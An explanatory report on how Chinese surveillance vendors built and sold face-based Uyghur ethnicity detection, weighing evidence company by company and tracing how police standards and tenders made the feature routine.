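# How surveillance vendors came to sell ethnicity detection, and what it means for foundation models

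## What is ethnicity detection, and how does it differ from face recognition?

Ethnicity detection is software that assigns a person in an image to an ethnic or racial category based on appearance. From about 2017, several large Chinese makers of cameras and face-analysis software offered it to police forces and other customers, usually as an extra field in video systems that already estimated the age and gender of passers-by. The category they offered most often was "Uyghur", the name of a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang, in north-west China. After journalists exposed the products, some vendors deleted the feature from their documents, and the United States restricted trade with several of them. Foundation models are large AI models that developers train on broad data and customers use for many tasks the models weren't specifically built for. They can often infer ethnicity from a photograph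 too, although no one set out to teach them to do so.

News reports and sales brochures tend to call all of this "facial recognition", a term with no agreed meaning. The Congressional Research Service notes in *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a briefing for US lawmakers, that companies sometimes market tools as facial recognition even when the tools cannot match a face to an identity.

### Three tasks

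*Facial Recognition Technologies* (Buolamwini, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2020), a primer for non-specialists, sorts face software by what the user wants to know: whether there is a face in the image, what kind of face it is, or whose face it is.

Face detection finds any faces in an image and returns their positions. It doesn't identify the people or describe what they are like. Almost all other face analysis depends on it, because later steps work on the cropped face.

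Face recognition compares one face with another. The one-to-one form, used to unlock a phone, outputs "same person" or "different person". The one-to-many form compares a face with a gallery of stored faces and returns a name, several candidates or no match. To recognize someone, either form needs a picture of them already in the system.

Ethnicity detection is a form of attribute inference, which takes a single face and returns a trait such as age, gender, or whether the person has glasses or a beard. Unlike face recognition, it doesn't need an earlier picture of the person and doesn't produce a name. Police can therefore use it to label people whose photographs they don't hold and whom face recognition couldn't identify.

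The distinction matters legally. H.R. 3782, a bill in the current US Congress, would bar the federal government from using facial recognition to verify identity. It defines the technology as a system that identifies a person from an image, so the ban would not cover an ethnicity detector, which doesn't identify anyone. The US standards agency NIST, which tests this kind of software, split its programme in 2023 into one track for identity matching and another for face analysis, such as age estimation.

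These tasks are harder to separate in a working product. The same camera may run all three on the same frame, and the Congressional Research Service notes that an identity system may estimate age or gender if that helps with the match.

### From a face to a score

Suppose an optician wants to count how many people passing the shop wear glasses. A camera records the street, and a detector finds each face and cuts it out. A neural network then turns the cut-out into a list of numbers, often several hundred of them, called an embedding. (Buolamwini and colleagues call it a "faceprint"; the Congressional Research Service uses "template".) The network gives similar images similar lists, so if each list is treated as a point in space, faces with glasses tend to gather in some regions and faces without them in others, even though no single number stands for glasses.

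A classifier turns the embedding into a probability for each of a fixed set of categories. In the simplest version it holds one weight for every number in the list. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results and adds a constant, which gives a sum *s*. It then squeezes *s* into the range from 0 to 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A sum of 0 gives 0.5, a sum of 1.6 gives about 0.83, and a sum of −2 gives about 0.12. The weights come from training, in which people label a large set of faces "glasses" or "no glasses" and a computer adjusts the weights until it classifies as many of those faces correctly as possible.

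The result, p, is the confidence score. A score of 0.83 means that 83 in 100 people with that score wear glasses only if someone has checked the scores against similar faces, in similar lighting and from a similar angle. A classifier trained on passport photographs can give 0.99 to a smudge in a night-time video and be wrong.

Someone still has to choose the threshold, the score above which a face counts as wearing glasses. If the optician sets it at 0.7, the face that scored 0.83 counts, but at 0.9 it doesn't. A lower threshold catches more real glasses but also mistakes more shadows and eyebrows for glasses. Buolamwini and colleagues illustrate the same trade-off for face recognition with five pairs of photographs scored from 0 to 100. As the threshold rises from 60 to 90, false matches disappear but false mismatches appear, and no threshold gets all five pairs right. A mistake gives the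 optician a wrong count, but in a police system a score above the threshold can set off an alarm, so the choice of threshold also affects how many people officers stop.

Face recognition starts from the same kind of embedding as ethnicity detection, but it computes how similar two embeddings are and compares that similarity with a threshold. To train a face recognition system, developers need to know which photographs show the same person, but not that person's ethnicity. To train an ethnicity detector, they also need ethnicity labels. Conor Healy of IPVM, a US publication on the surveillance industry, emphasized this difference in evidence to the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial panel in London. In *Uyghur Surveillance & Ethnicity Detection Analytics in China*, Healy (2021) called ethnicity detection a separate technology and a significant investment that would take thousands of hand-picked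 Uyghur faces and probably thousands of hours of work. The hours are an outsider's estimate, and a company that already owns a good face network can reuse most of it. But a supervised classifier still has a "Uyghur" category only because somebody decided to include one.

### What an ethnicity label is

Anyone who doubts a label for glasses can check the photograph again, but this doesn't work for ethnicity, which is a matter of descent, language, self-description and official registration, none of them visible in a photograph. Buolamwini and colleagues treat race and ethnicity as socially constructed categories that differ between societies and over time, and observe that developers still sort people by their own notions of these categories.

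So the label has to come from somewhere other than the face. One possible source is an identity record. Chinese identity cards print the holder's official ethnic group, one of 56 that the state recognises, so a photograph from such a record is already labelled. The label is then a legal fact about the person. For example, if one parent is Uyghur and the other is Han, China's majority group, they must register their child as one or the other. Another source is an annotator, who looks at a picture and types in a category. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Facial recognition* (2019) describes training data as typically labelled by a human in this way. This label records what the annotator thinks members of the group look like, so even a model that reproduces it perfectly has only learned the annotator's opinion.

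In both cases, the model learns to use whatever in the pictures correlates with the label. That may be the shape of a face, or equally a beard, a headscarf, or the kind of camera that took most of the pictures of one group. The model has access only to appearance, so its output is best read as meaning that the image resembles the images that carried the label.

The developer also chooses the categories, and the classifier can assign only those. Software that offers only "Uyghur" and "non-Uyghur" will label a Kazakh, a Turkish tourist and a Han Chinese man with a heavy beard as one or the other. The camera maker Tiandy supplied a software development kit whose possible values for race were "yellow", "black", "white" and "the Uyghurs". No census or anthropology textbook uses a scheme like that, which makes sense only as a list of the groups a particular customer wanted to pick out.

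### The Uyghurs and the policing of Xinjiang

The Uyghurs are a Turkic people, predominantly Sunni Muslim, whose homeland is the Xinjiang Uyghur Autonomous Region, which covers a sixth of China's territory. They made up over 75 per cent of the region's population in 1953. They now make up about 45 per cent of its nearly 26 million people, and Han Chinese about 42 per cent. After riots in the regional capital, Urumqi, in 2009 and later violent attacks in Xinjiang and other parts of China, the government began a "Strike Hard" campaign against terrorism and religious "extremism" in May 2014. Policing became much heavier from 2016. The UN human rights office, OHCHR (2022), describes checkpoints with heavily armed officers, cameras with facial recognition, and a police database, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, that pools information about individuals and flags some for possible detention.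 A leaked speech by the minister for public security put the number of small "convenience police stations" at 7,629. Private companies supplied much of the equipment. In a Brookings Institution paper, Millward and Peterson (2020) counted more than 1,400 Chinese firms providing face, voice and gait recognition. OHCHR concluded from 40 interviews, official papers and leaked files that the authorities had arbitrarily detained Uyghurs and members of other mostly Muslim minorities on a large scale, at least between 2017 and 2019, and that this may amount to crimes against humanity. It is more guarded about the surveillance system, much of which it reports as alleged, than about the detentions.

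China's government rejects these findings. It says that separatists and extremists carried out thousands of attacks in Xinjiang between 1990 and 2016, that its response followed the law, that the detention sites were vocational training centres, and that there has been no terrorist incident since. The State Council Information Office, in *CPC Guidelines for Governing Xinjiang in the New Era* (2025), credits its policy with ending the violence and dismisses the charges of genocide and forced labour as lies. The state news agency Xinhua, in *Slanderer Adrian Zenz's Xinjiang-related Fallacies Versus the Truth* (2021), wrote that such surveillance technology is common internationally and that Xinjiang's monitoring equipment "cannot automatically identify or target a particular ethnic group". That claim covers only what the authorities have installed in one region, and it is hard to reconcile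 with manuals in which Chinese manufacturers listed Uyghur detection as a function and tenders in which police elsewhere in China asked for it by name. Human Rights Watch, in *China* (2026), still describes a decade of repression amounting to crimes against humanity.

An episode from 2019 shows what a face-only label would add to such a system. ChinaFile's *'Because There Were Cameras, I Didn't Ask Any Questions'* describes how Vera Zhou, a University of Washington student, got through checkpoints outside her own police precinct in Xinjiang by claiming to have forgotten her identity card and acting like a rich Han student from the city. One day at a shopping mall she forgot to do this, scanned her card and looked into the camera. An alarm went off and guards took her aside. Her usual trick worked because the check depended on a document, and without one the guards had only their own impression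 of her. Ethnicity detection replaces that impression with a score, which a camera can produce from across a street for someone who has shown no papers.

### How the feature reaches a buyer

Customers rarely buy ethnicity detection as a product in its own right. It comes as a field inside something else.

The most direct way to offer ethnicity detection is to build it into the camera. Many "smart" cameras analyse faces on the device and send a short record with each picture, listing the time, the place, and the person's estimated age, gender and whether they wear glasses. A manufacturer can add ethnicity to that record, as Hikvision, the world's largest maker of surveillance equipment, did for a camera on its Chinese website. Operators can then search stored footage by any of these details. A patent filing by the face-analysis company SenseTime includes the example of a search for "a middle-aged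 Uyghur man with sunglasses and a beard".

Other buyers write their own software. For them, a vendor supplies an SDK, a kit of ready-made program parts, with a manual that lists every value the parts can return. Cloud companies sell the same function through an API. The customer's program sends an image over the internet and gets back a set of answers with confidence scores. In an API guide from the Chinese cloud company Kingsoft, the software labelled a sample face as Uyghur with 48.7 per cent confidence. Cloud customers are not necessarily police. Alibaba's version was part of a service for screening images and videos that people post online.

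The police platform is at the far end, where it collects the output of thousands of cameras and acts on it. Dahua, Hikvision's main rival, advertised one with "real-time Uyghur warnings". When a camera produced the label, the platform could automatically send officers a report, so a threshold like the one in the optician's example would determine when police were alerted.

These routes leave different evidence. An SDK manual describes every field for engineers, so it can reveal what a brochure omits. It shows that the software had the function, but not that any police force turned it on. A tender shows what the police wanted to buy, which may differ from what they got. Only a document from an actual deployment, or a reporter who has seen one, can show that police used the function.

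Most of the evidence came to light through IPVM (Internet Protocol Video Market), which began as a trade publication for people who install security systems. John Honovich founded it in 2008 after five years in product management at facial-recognition companies in Silicon Valley. Time's *John Honovich* recounts that he did so because vendors kept exaggerating what their products could do. IPVM's staff, by then about 30 journalists and researchers, later applied the same scrutiny to the industry's business in Xinjiang. The Atlantic's *The Tech Site That Took On China's Surveillance State* (2022) notes that the US State Department has drawn on their work in its reports on China.

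IPVM's researchers search vendors' websites, in Chinese, for manuals, test reports and job advertisements. They also read patents, technical standards and government tenders, then ask the company about what they find. The page often disappears soon afterwards, so the public record relies heavily on IPVM, a small publisher that says it aims to expose unethical surveillance. Its interpretations deserve the same caution as any campaigner's, but the documents need less because the vendors wrote them. The researchers found one of the best known, a Huawei test report marked confidential, through a Google search and downloaded it from Huawei's own website.

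## What did Chinese vendors offer, and how do we know?

Since 2018, journalists and researchers have linked more than a dozen Chinese companies to ethnicity detection, mostly through patents, software manuals, product pages, a test report and a contract. The evidence falls into five grades. A patent application shows only that the company had the idea. An SDK field, an API guide or a camera's specification is evidence that the company built the function, or at least advertised it. A passing test report shows that the function ran. A contract is evidence of a sale, and police records of the software running are evidence of use. Evidence at a higher grade doesn't guarantee the lower ones, because a county can buy software that never works.

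The table gives the strongest public evidence for each company.

| Company | Strongest evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Hikvision | County contract that specifies its software, December 2022 | Sale, through another contractor |
| Huawei and Megvii | Joint test report, January 2018 | Working function |
| Dahua | SDK field; police-platform documents, 2019 and 2020 | Built function, offered to police |
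| Uniview | SDK field, found in 2020 | Built function |
| Tiandy | SDK fields, July 2020 | Built function |
| Alibaba | API guide, found in December 2020 | Built function, which the company acknowledged |
| Kingsoft | API guide, August 2020 | Advertised function, which the company says didn't work |
| Yitu, CloudWalk | New York Times reporting, April 2019 | Product, according to the newspaper |
| SenseTime | New York Times reporting; patent filing, July 2019 | Product, according to the newspaper; idea, in its own documents |
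| Intellifusion, SensingTech | Patent filings, 2018 and 2019 | Idea |
| Baidu | Patent filing, 2019 | Idea, with no ethnic group named |

There is good evidence that police used the software, but it doesn't identify their suppliers, so no company in the table reaches the level of use.

### Police use

That evidence comes from Paul Mozur's investigation in The New York Times of 14 April 2019. According to The China Project's *'Automated racism'*, Mozur drew on five people with direct knowledge of the systems, on databases used by police, and on procurement papers and advertising. The software picked Uyghurs out of camera footage by their appearance and kept a searchable record of their movements. In the central Chinese city of Sanmenxia, the authorities ran a system that checked 500,000 times in one month whether residents were Uyghurs. Police were also using the technology in the wealthy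 eastern cities of Hangzhou and Wenzhou and across the coastal province of Fujian, thousands of kilometres from Xinjiang. Almost two dozen police departments in 16 provinces and regions had sought it since 2018.

The Sanmenxia figure works out at about 17,000 checks a day. It counts face scans, so one commuter may be counted many times, and it doesn't show how many people the software labelled Uyghur or what officers did about them. It does show that a city routinely ran the function on ordinary residents, which a manual could not establish. The figure of almost two dozen departments comes from procurement papers, so it shows how many sought the software, not how many used it.

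Mozur added on Twitter that police also screened for the faces of drug users, mentally ill people and petitioners (citizens bringing complaints to the authorities). A stranger's face doesn't show that they have filed a petition, so those searches presumably match faces against lists of known people, whereas the Uyghur label doesn't need such a list.

The investigation named five companies that had worked on the technology: Yitu, Megvii, SenseTime, CloudWalk and Hikvision. Neither The China Project nor HKFP's *Authorities using facial recognition tech track Uighur Muslims across China* (2019) connects any of them with the Sanmenxia system. The Ministry of Public Security, which oversees China's police, didn't answer the newspaper's faxed questions. That November, IPVM studied government tenders that specified Uyghur detection, but couldn't tell from them who supplied it.

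### Hikvision

The record for Hikvision is the longest. In 2018, its demonstration at the AI Cloud World Summit, a conference in China, included an "ethnic minority" label, apparently by accident. Healy notes that the demonstration didn't specify which minority the software was detecting.

The camera page that IPVM found in November 2019 was more specific. On its Chinese website, Hikvision said the camera could determine a person's sex, ethnicity ("such as Uyghurs, Han") and skin colour, and whether they had a beard or wore glasses, a mask or a hat. It gave a single accuracy figure, at least 90 per cent, for all of these attributes, which seems more like marketing than a measurement.

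Google first indexed Hikvision's page in April 2019, and the page listed its last update as the same month. Also that month, one of Mozur's unnamed sources said Hikvision had begun phasing out minority recognition in 2018. IPVM concluded that the phase-out hadn't happened. A phase-out that had only begun could have left some models untouched, but a company removing the feature had little reason to publish a new page advertising it. Hikvision deleted the page soon after IPVM asked about it and declined to comment.

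Hikvision first addressed the subject directly in 2020, in a statement to the Danish newspaper Politiken. It acknowledged having produced a "recognition function" but denied that the function focused on any single ethnic group. It said it had removed the function through an update to the cameras' firmware and that current products no longer had it. The denial is hard to reconcile with a page whose only two examples of ethnicity were Uyghurs and Han. IPVM's *Hikvision Admits Minority Recognition, Now Claims Canceled* suggests that the statement may refer only to the general "minority" label from the 2018 demonstration, in which case Hikvision could have removed that label, as it said, and still been selling Uyghur detection. The company declined to clarify and gave Politiken no proof of the removal.

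Job advertisements also raised the question of where training data might come from. Healy describes postings for a "Hikvision Xinjiang Research Institute" in an armed police camp in Urumqi, where staff would mainly label images and video. Applicants had to be Han. Hikvision deleted the postings, said the jobs were meant to serve commercial customers, and denied that the institute existed. Developers need labelled images to train an ethnicity classifier, but also for almost every other kind of video analysis, and Healy accepts that the purpose of these jobs is unclear.

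In July 2022 Hikvision again said it had stopped equipping cameras to identify minorities. That December the government of Chengmai County, on the southern island of Hainan, awarded a $6 million contract for a surveillance system built from Hikvision products. IPVM obtained a copy of the 85-page contract and published its findings in July 2023. According to Candid.Technology, the order included 210 Hikvision cameras and analysis software that classified people as unknown, non-minority or Uyghur. The contract listed Uyghur detection as part of the software's "Standard Configuration", so the county apparently didn't have to order it as an extra.

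This is the strongest evidence against Hikvision's account, because the contract names a product and its possible outputs more than two years after the company's statement to Politiken. But according to a correction in The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* (2023), the county specified Hikvision products but didn't award the contract directly to the company. Whoever drafted the specification could also have copied it from an old product sheet, and a contract can't show what the installed software did. Hikvision could have offered either explanation, but it didn't reply to IPVM.

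Hikvision did reply publicly to the next inquiry. In *Partner Letter: Minjiang University* (2023), dated 10 November, it told its business partners that IPVM had asked about a project the company had won at a university in Fujian. IPVM said the project included "fasting month" alerts for "ethnic minority students", an apparent reference to Ramadan. Hikvision answered that it "does not offer ethnic minority recognition". Even if that is true, a system could in principle single out minority students without analysing anyone's face, because a university already holds its students' registered ethnicity.

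### Dahua

In November 2020 an engineer, Serge Bazanski, examined code that Dahua had posted on GitHub. One line listed "Uygur" among the attributes that the code could filter by. Dahua's SDK also included an ethnicity check with the result "Uyghur/Non-Uyghur", alongside beard analysis. Dahua took the code down after Bazanski tweeted about it, and denied to the South China Morning Post that any product it sold had an "ethnicity-focused recognition function".

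Three months later, IPVM and the Los Angeles Times published documents about Dahua's police software. Dahua had used the phrase "real-time Uyghur warnings" in a December 2019 document about Heart of City, its platform for police and city authorities, and again in a March 2020 document. The Los Angeles Times article *Major camera company can sort people by race* also reported references to a "real-time warning for non-local Uighurs" and, in the guide to another policing tool, a category of "Uighurs with hidden terrorist inclinations".

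Neither category can be determined from a face alone. A camera can label somebody as Uyghur by appearance, but to establish that they aren't local, the system must also identify them or fail to find them in a register of residents. Healy says the criteria for "hidden terrorist inclinations" are unknown, and points to reports that a full beard, owning knives or visiting a mosque can be enough to put someone in such a category. Dahua probably meant police to combine the face label with records they already held. This would fit the warning's requirement for equipment able to "support reporting Uighur attributes", with the camera supplying only the label.

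Dahua's denial concerned what it sells, and the documents contradict it fairly directly. Biometric Update's *Investigation reveals Dahua biometric systems sent ethnicity warnings to Chinese police* notes that many of the references were on Dahua's product support portal, which explains its products to users. Dahua might have withdrawn the feature between March and November 2020, but it didn't claim that, and it didn't answer the Los Angeles Times. The newspaper could not establish whether anyone had deployed the feature, so Biometric Update's headline goes further than the evidence allows. Healy counts nearly $1 billion in surveillance contracts for Dahua in Xinjiang but doesn't tie the Uyghur warning to any of them.

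Another Dahua document, an API guide for a residential security platform, surfaced later. IPVM's *Dahua Specifies Uyghur Man Whose Religion is Islam In Community Security API* describes an entry in it for a Uyghur Muslim man. Face analysis doesn't usually return a religion, so the entry looks more like a resident's record that somebody enters by hand or imports from a register. If so, it is evidence of ethnic record-keeping rather than ethnicity detection.

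### Huawei and Megvii

The test report that IPVM found on Huawei's website is dated 8 January 2018. It records an interoperability test, which checked whether software from Megvii, one of China's largest face-recognition firms, ran properly on equipment from Huawei, the telecommunications company. Huawei supplied the servers, storage, network equipment, cloud platform and cameras. IPVM's *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020) reproduces the results. Huawei verified dozens of "basic functions", including a "Uyghur alert", which passed. Megvii's software also passed a separate check on whether it could determine ethnicity as one of a face's attributes.

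A pass means the function ran on Huawei's equipment. It doesn't measure accuracy, and the report doesn't mention where anyone had installed the system. Still, the report is the only public document about a named vendor that shows someone trying the function and recording that it worked.

Huawei and Megvii both accepted that the report was real, according to Drew Harwell and Eva Dou (2020) of The Washington Post, who broke the story with IPVM. Huawei said the report was "simply a test" without real-world application, and that the company had supplied only general-purpose products. The report supports part of this, since Megvii supplied the face analysis and Huawei supplied equipment that could have run many other programs. IPVM asked how Huawei could be sure that nobody had used the system. Huawei's online marketplace offered a Megvii face-recognition product with a note that the two firms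 had completed an interoperability test, though IPVM couldn't establish whether it was the same test.

Huawei soon issued a broader denial, saying it doesn't "develop or sell systems that identify people by their ethnic group". It also called the wording of its own report "completely unacceptable" and said it was investigating. Within days Dou and Harwell reported that Huawei had worked with dozens of security contractors on surveillance products, and that marketing documents advertised some of them as able to identify ethnicity. Huawei's claim that it doesn't develop such systems may still be true, if contractors wrote the face analysis in every case. Whether it sells them depends on whether promoting a partner's software that runs on Huawei's own platform counts as selling.

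Megvii's position is weaker. It told IPVM that its products "are not designed or customized to target or label ethnic groups", and a month later told the BBC that it had never developed ethnic-labelling products. But the software in the test report was Megvii's own, and it had passed the tests for both the ethnicity attribute and the Uyghur alert. Megvii would not discuss the report with IPVM on the record.

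China's Foreign Ministry called the reports "purely slander" in a statement to CNBC. It said that the authorities legally used facial recognition in some public places to prevent crime, as other countries do, and that the measures did not target any ethnic group. The charge of slander fails against the test report, which both companies had acknowledged. The test report doesn't show what police do, so the evidence against the ministry on that question is the Times investigation and the police tenders.

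### Alibaba Cloud and Kingsoft

Alibaba Cloud, Alibaba's cloud-computing arm, included ethnicity detection in Cloud Shield, a service that screens websites' text, pictures and video for pornography, terrorism, spam and politically sensitive material. The Standard's *Alibaba says ethnic tag removed in cloud software* quotes checks from an archived copy of the documentation, including "glasses inspection", "smile detection", whether the person is "ethnic" and "Is it Uighur". Elsewhere, Alibaba wrote "Uyghur" in brackets after "minority", as though the words meant the same thing.

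IPVM gives the example of a Uyghur woman who streams a video about her first day at university. If the site has switched on the check for ethnicity, the software could flag her video for review or removal, whatever she talks about. Ethnicity detection can therefore affect people who never pass a police camera. Radio Free Asia's *Alibaba Cloud Services Offered Racial Profiling of Uyghurs to Commercial Clients* reports that Alibaba's English-language service for customers outside China didn't list the function.

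In December 2020, Alibaba Cloud first said that it had used the feature only in a testing environment. Its parent company then said that it was "dismayed to learn" that the cloud unit had developed the feature, that no customer had deployed it, and that it had eliminated "any ethnic tag" from its products. HKFP's *Alibaba dismayed that Alibaba Cloud developed feature* (2020) reports this second statement, which confirms that Alibaba built the feature but leaves its use in dispute. API guides tell customers which functions they can call, so publishing this one was odd if the feature never left testing. But the guide doesn't show that any customer used the feature, and only Alibaba's logs could show that.

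Kingsoft, a smaller cloud provider, offered "Uyghur, non-Uyghur" as a face attribute in an API guide of August 2020. After IPVM found the guide, the company withdrew what it called a "misleading product" and promised to review its whole API platform. It also denied that the software could distinguish or identify Uyghurs. Kingsoft was the only vendor to defend itself by saying that its product didn't work, and the claim could be true. A classifier returns a number for any face, whether or not it has learned anything useful, and the guide's sample score of 48.7 per cent is close to even odds. But one sample can't settle the matter, because a good classifier also gives middling scores to some faces.

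### Uniview and Tiandy

Uniview is China's third-largest maker of video surveillance equipment, after Hikvision and Dahua. In 2020 IPVM downloaded an SDK from Uniview's website whose code for ethnicity included only one group, the Uyghurs. Uniview later deleted the SDK. Its sister company Bresee, which specialises in face recognition, wrote in a document that its "ethnicity" attribute covered Uyghurs, Tibetans and Han. This is a rare case of a vendor naming a minority other than Uyghurs. Bresee also partnered with Huawei, and a presentation on their joint system lists ethnicity among 17 face attributes that Bresee's software could detect. Uniview didn't answer repeated requests for comment.

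IPVM's *Uniview PRC China Investigation* misinterpreted Chinese documents at least twice. It first said Uniview had helped write six police standards that call for ethnicity or skin-colour analysis, and later corrected the number to two. It also placed a Uniview project in "Kunlun County" in Tibet, when Kunlun was the name of a system that police had deployed in Hunan province. The documents themselves have proved more reliable. Huawei and Megvii confirmed theirs, while Hikvision and Alibaba each acknowledged making the kind of function IPVM described.

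Tiandy's July 2020 SDK was more detailed than most. Besides the list of races that included "the Uyghurs", it had a separate estimator that scored each face from 0 to 100 and counted anything above 50 as an ethnic minority, so Tiandy had set the threshold itself. The specifications of several of its cameras also mentioned ethnicity. For one of them, Tiandy warned buyers that "age and ethnicity statistics are imprecise", in contrast to Hikvision's 90 per cent. IPVM's *Tiandy PRC China Surveillance Giant* reports that the company didn't reply to its questions.

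### The patents

In January 2021 IPVM published a set of patent filings that mention ethnicity. They are the weakest evidence in the record, because patent drafters tend to list many possible uses to make the claim as broad as they can. But the filings do show how ordinary the category had become to the people writing them.

Huawei filed its application in July 2018 together with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state's main research institution. The application mainly addresses the trouble software has describing pedestrians whose posture varies. It lists "Race (Han, Uighur)" only as one of the attributes the software might return. Megvii's filing of June 2019 describes a way of correcting wrongly labelled faces in a database, with the possible labels "Han, Uyghur, non-Han, non-Uyghur, and unknown". Megvii added that the system could connect directly to face recognition that the police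 had already built, which suggests that the police were an intended customer.

SenseTime's July 2019 filing gives the example of searching for a bearded Uyghur man in sunglasses and also mentions looking for a Uyghur wearing a mask. Intellifusion described Uyghur detection in a 2018 filing about image retrieval. In 2019, SensingTech described sorting pictures of pedestrians into two categories, one of which was Uyghur. Alibaba and Baidu mentioned ethnicity without naming any group. Alibaba's main example was an office attendance system, and it added only that other applications could divide people by race, ethnicity or region.

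BBC News' *Huawei patent mentions use of Uighur-spotting tech* reports the companies' replies. Huawei said identifying race was never part of the research project and should never have become part of the application, and it planned to ask the patent office for permission to delete the reference. Megvii called the language in its application "open to misunderstanding" and said it would withdraw the application. SenseTime called its references "regrettable" and said the filing predated its code of ethics, which it had begun to draft in mid-2019, at about the time it filed the patent. Baidu said the passage illustrated what an attribute model is and didn't describe an intended use.

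No other public document contradicts that explanation for Baidu or for Alibaba's patent, but the same isn't true of Alibaba's API guide. Huawei and Megvii are harder to believe, because the test report shows that they tried a Uyghur alert together six months before Huawei's filing and seventeen months before Megvii's.

### What the record leaves out

The Chinese embassy in Washington responded to the patent story by saying that cameras in public places in Xinjiang did not "target any specific ethnicity" (Asher-Schapiro, *Chinese tech patents tools that can detect, track Uighurs*). The vendors' documents can't test that claim because they describe products, and the clearest evidence of purchase and use comes from other parts of China, such as Chengmai and Sanmenxia. Police in Xinjiang can already read a person's official ethnicity from an identity card at a checkpoint, so ethnicity detection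 may have been more useful to police elsewhere, who were looking for a small minority in a large crowd. There is too little evidence from Xinjiang to confirm this inference.

The record is even thinner because Hikvision, Dahua, Huawei, Alibaba, Kingsoft and Uniview took down the pages, code or guides that had exposed them. As early as November 2019, IPVM suspected that manufacturers were censoring themselves even on their Chinese-language sites, because it couldn't find another camera whose description openly mentioned Uyghurs. A company with no recent documents about the feature may have dropped it or may only have stopped publishing the manual.

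## Why did police purchasing turn ethnicity into a standard feature?

Chinese police forces buy video systems by publishing lists of the functions they want, and by 2018 some of those lists included ethnicity detection. Much of the wording comes from technical standards, which the Ministry of Public Security and local police write with the companies that sell the equipment. Vendors that wanted police contracts therefore had a commercial reason to offer the feature, and some had helped write the standards behind it.

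### From a standard to a contract

Suppose a county police bureau wants 300 new cameras. Its officers aren't specialists in computer vision, so they assemble the specification from a ministry standard, a provincial standard, the tender a neighbouring county published last year and perhaps a manufacturer's product sheet. The specification may run to hundreds of lines on resolution, storage and night vision, and it includes a list of what the software must report about a face, such as age, gender, glasses and ethnicity. Companies answer the tender line by line, and one that can't confirm a line risks losing points, or the contract, to a rival that can.

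According to Healy, standards govern what public tenders specify, and therefore who wins them. Adding a line about ethnicity to a tender costs the bureau nothing. The vendor pays mostly once, for labelled faces and training, and can then put the same software in every camera. Maintaining a second version without the ethnicity field would be extra work, which may be why Chengmai County ordered Uyghur detection as part of a "Standard Configuration".

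Officials also buy often, and each purchase gives them another chance to copy the previous list. ChinaFile found that Xiqiao, a small district of a fairly ordinary Chinese city, bought surveillance equipment at least six times between 2006 and 2019, aiming for at least 1,400 cameras.

### The standards

The most explicit document is a 2017 ministry draft on face recognition in surveillance systems, which IPVM made public in November 2019. Under "face attribute recognition", the draft lists ethnicity with two possible answers, Uyghur and non-Uyghur, and requires only 70 per cent accuracy. Software that always answered "non-Uyghur" would pass if tested on passers-by in most Chinese cities.

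The ministry apparently never issued a final version. Healy allows that IPVM's publicity may have contributed, but that could explain only the end of a two-year delay. Dahua's software kit, which surfaced in 2020, used nearly the same words as the draft. It listed "Uyghur/Non-Uyghur" as the options for ethnicity under the heading "Face Attribute Recognition". IPVM translated the phrases from both texts, which may make them look more alike than they are. Still, most likely either Dahua's engineers worked from the draft or both texts were based on an earlier one.

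The standard that the ministry did publish in 2017, GA/T 1400.3, defines the database in which police store what their cameras capture. Its fields include "ethnicity" and "skin color", but it doesn't name any group. Healy reads "ethnicity" there as shorthand for Uyghur. The draft and the later tenders support this as an account of how police used the field, but the designers may have included it out of habit, because Chinese identity cards already record ethnic group. The cards don't record skin color, so habit doesn't explain that field.

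A police database can also have an ethnicity field without using software to detect ethnicity. A classifier can fill the field from a face, an officer can fill it from an identity record, or it can stay blank. Greg Walton of the Canadian think-tank SecDev, who studies live police databases, said in *China found using surveillance firms to help write ethnic-tracking specs* that many of them already have ethnicity fields but that police don't always fill them in. He thought the standards might describe what the government hoped to collect more than what it had.

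Later standards kept the idea. Biometric Update's *China's controversial face biometrics standards co-authored by Dahua, Hikvision, Yitu* summarises the ministry's two standards and IPVM's findings about who wrote them. The table also includes the draft and a provincial standard from Shaanxi, in north-west China.

| Standard | Issuer | Relevant field | Companies reported as co-drafters |
|---|---|---|---|
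| Draft, 2017 | Ministry of Public Security | Uyghur or non-Uyghur | None reported |
| GA/T 1400.3-2017 | Ministry of Public Security | Ethnicity, skin colour | Uniview, Dahua, Hikvision |
| GA/T 1756-2020 | Ministry of Public Security | Skin colour (white, black, yellow, brown, other) | Yitu |
| DB61/T 1885-2024 | Shaanxi province | Ethnicity code, optional | Dahua, SenseTime's Xi'an company and others |

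Healy also lists two local standards from 2017 and 2020 with similar fields, and gets the origin of one wrong. Healy describes DB4403/T 43-2020 as a Xinjiang standard, but the digits after DB are the code of the place that issued it, and 4403 is Shenzhen. The same prefix appears on Shenzhen Administration for Market Regulation's *Security Requirements for Parking Lots* (2020), whereas Xinjiang Administration for Market Regulation's *Guidelines for setting up video surveillance for hazardous waste environmental management* (2024) begins with DB65. IPVM's report of March 2021, as Asher-Schapiro summarises it, covered standards from Henan, Xinjiang and Shenzhen, so a Xinjiang standard did exist, and Healy has probably attached Shenzhen's number to it. According to Healy, the standard shows that police wanted a score from 0 to 100 for how likely a person was to belong to an unnamed ethnic group.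 Tiandy's software kit of July 2020 returned a score on the same scale.

The most recent document, the Shaanxi Administration for Market Regulation's *Specification for Objects Attribute Description of Public Safety Video Analysis* (2024), sets out 31 fields for every face. Gender, age range, hairstyle and whether the person has glasses, a mask or a beard are compulsory, while ethnicity is optional, as are moustache shape and whether the person is wearing a hat. The ethnicity field's identifier is "EthicCode", apparently a misspelling of "EthnicCode".

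### What "recommended" means

The "/T" in a standard's number marks the whole document as recommended, and a standard can also make a single field optional, as Shaanxi's does with ethnicity. Formally, a vendor can comply without offering ethnicity detection.

According to IPVM, buyers and sellers treat the optional features as requirements. Healy quotes a shop selling copies of the standards that advised customers to read "recommended" as "mandatory", though this advice has no legal force. Other documents that cite the standards are better evidence. In November 2020, for example, a small "smart" housing project in Beijing required its camera suppliers to meet a standard that allows sorting by skin tone, ethnicity and hairstyle. Such a requirement makes compliance a condition of the contract, even if the standard itself is only recommended.

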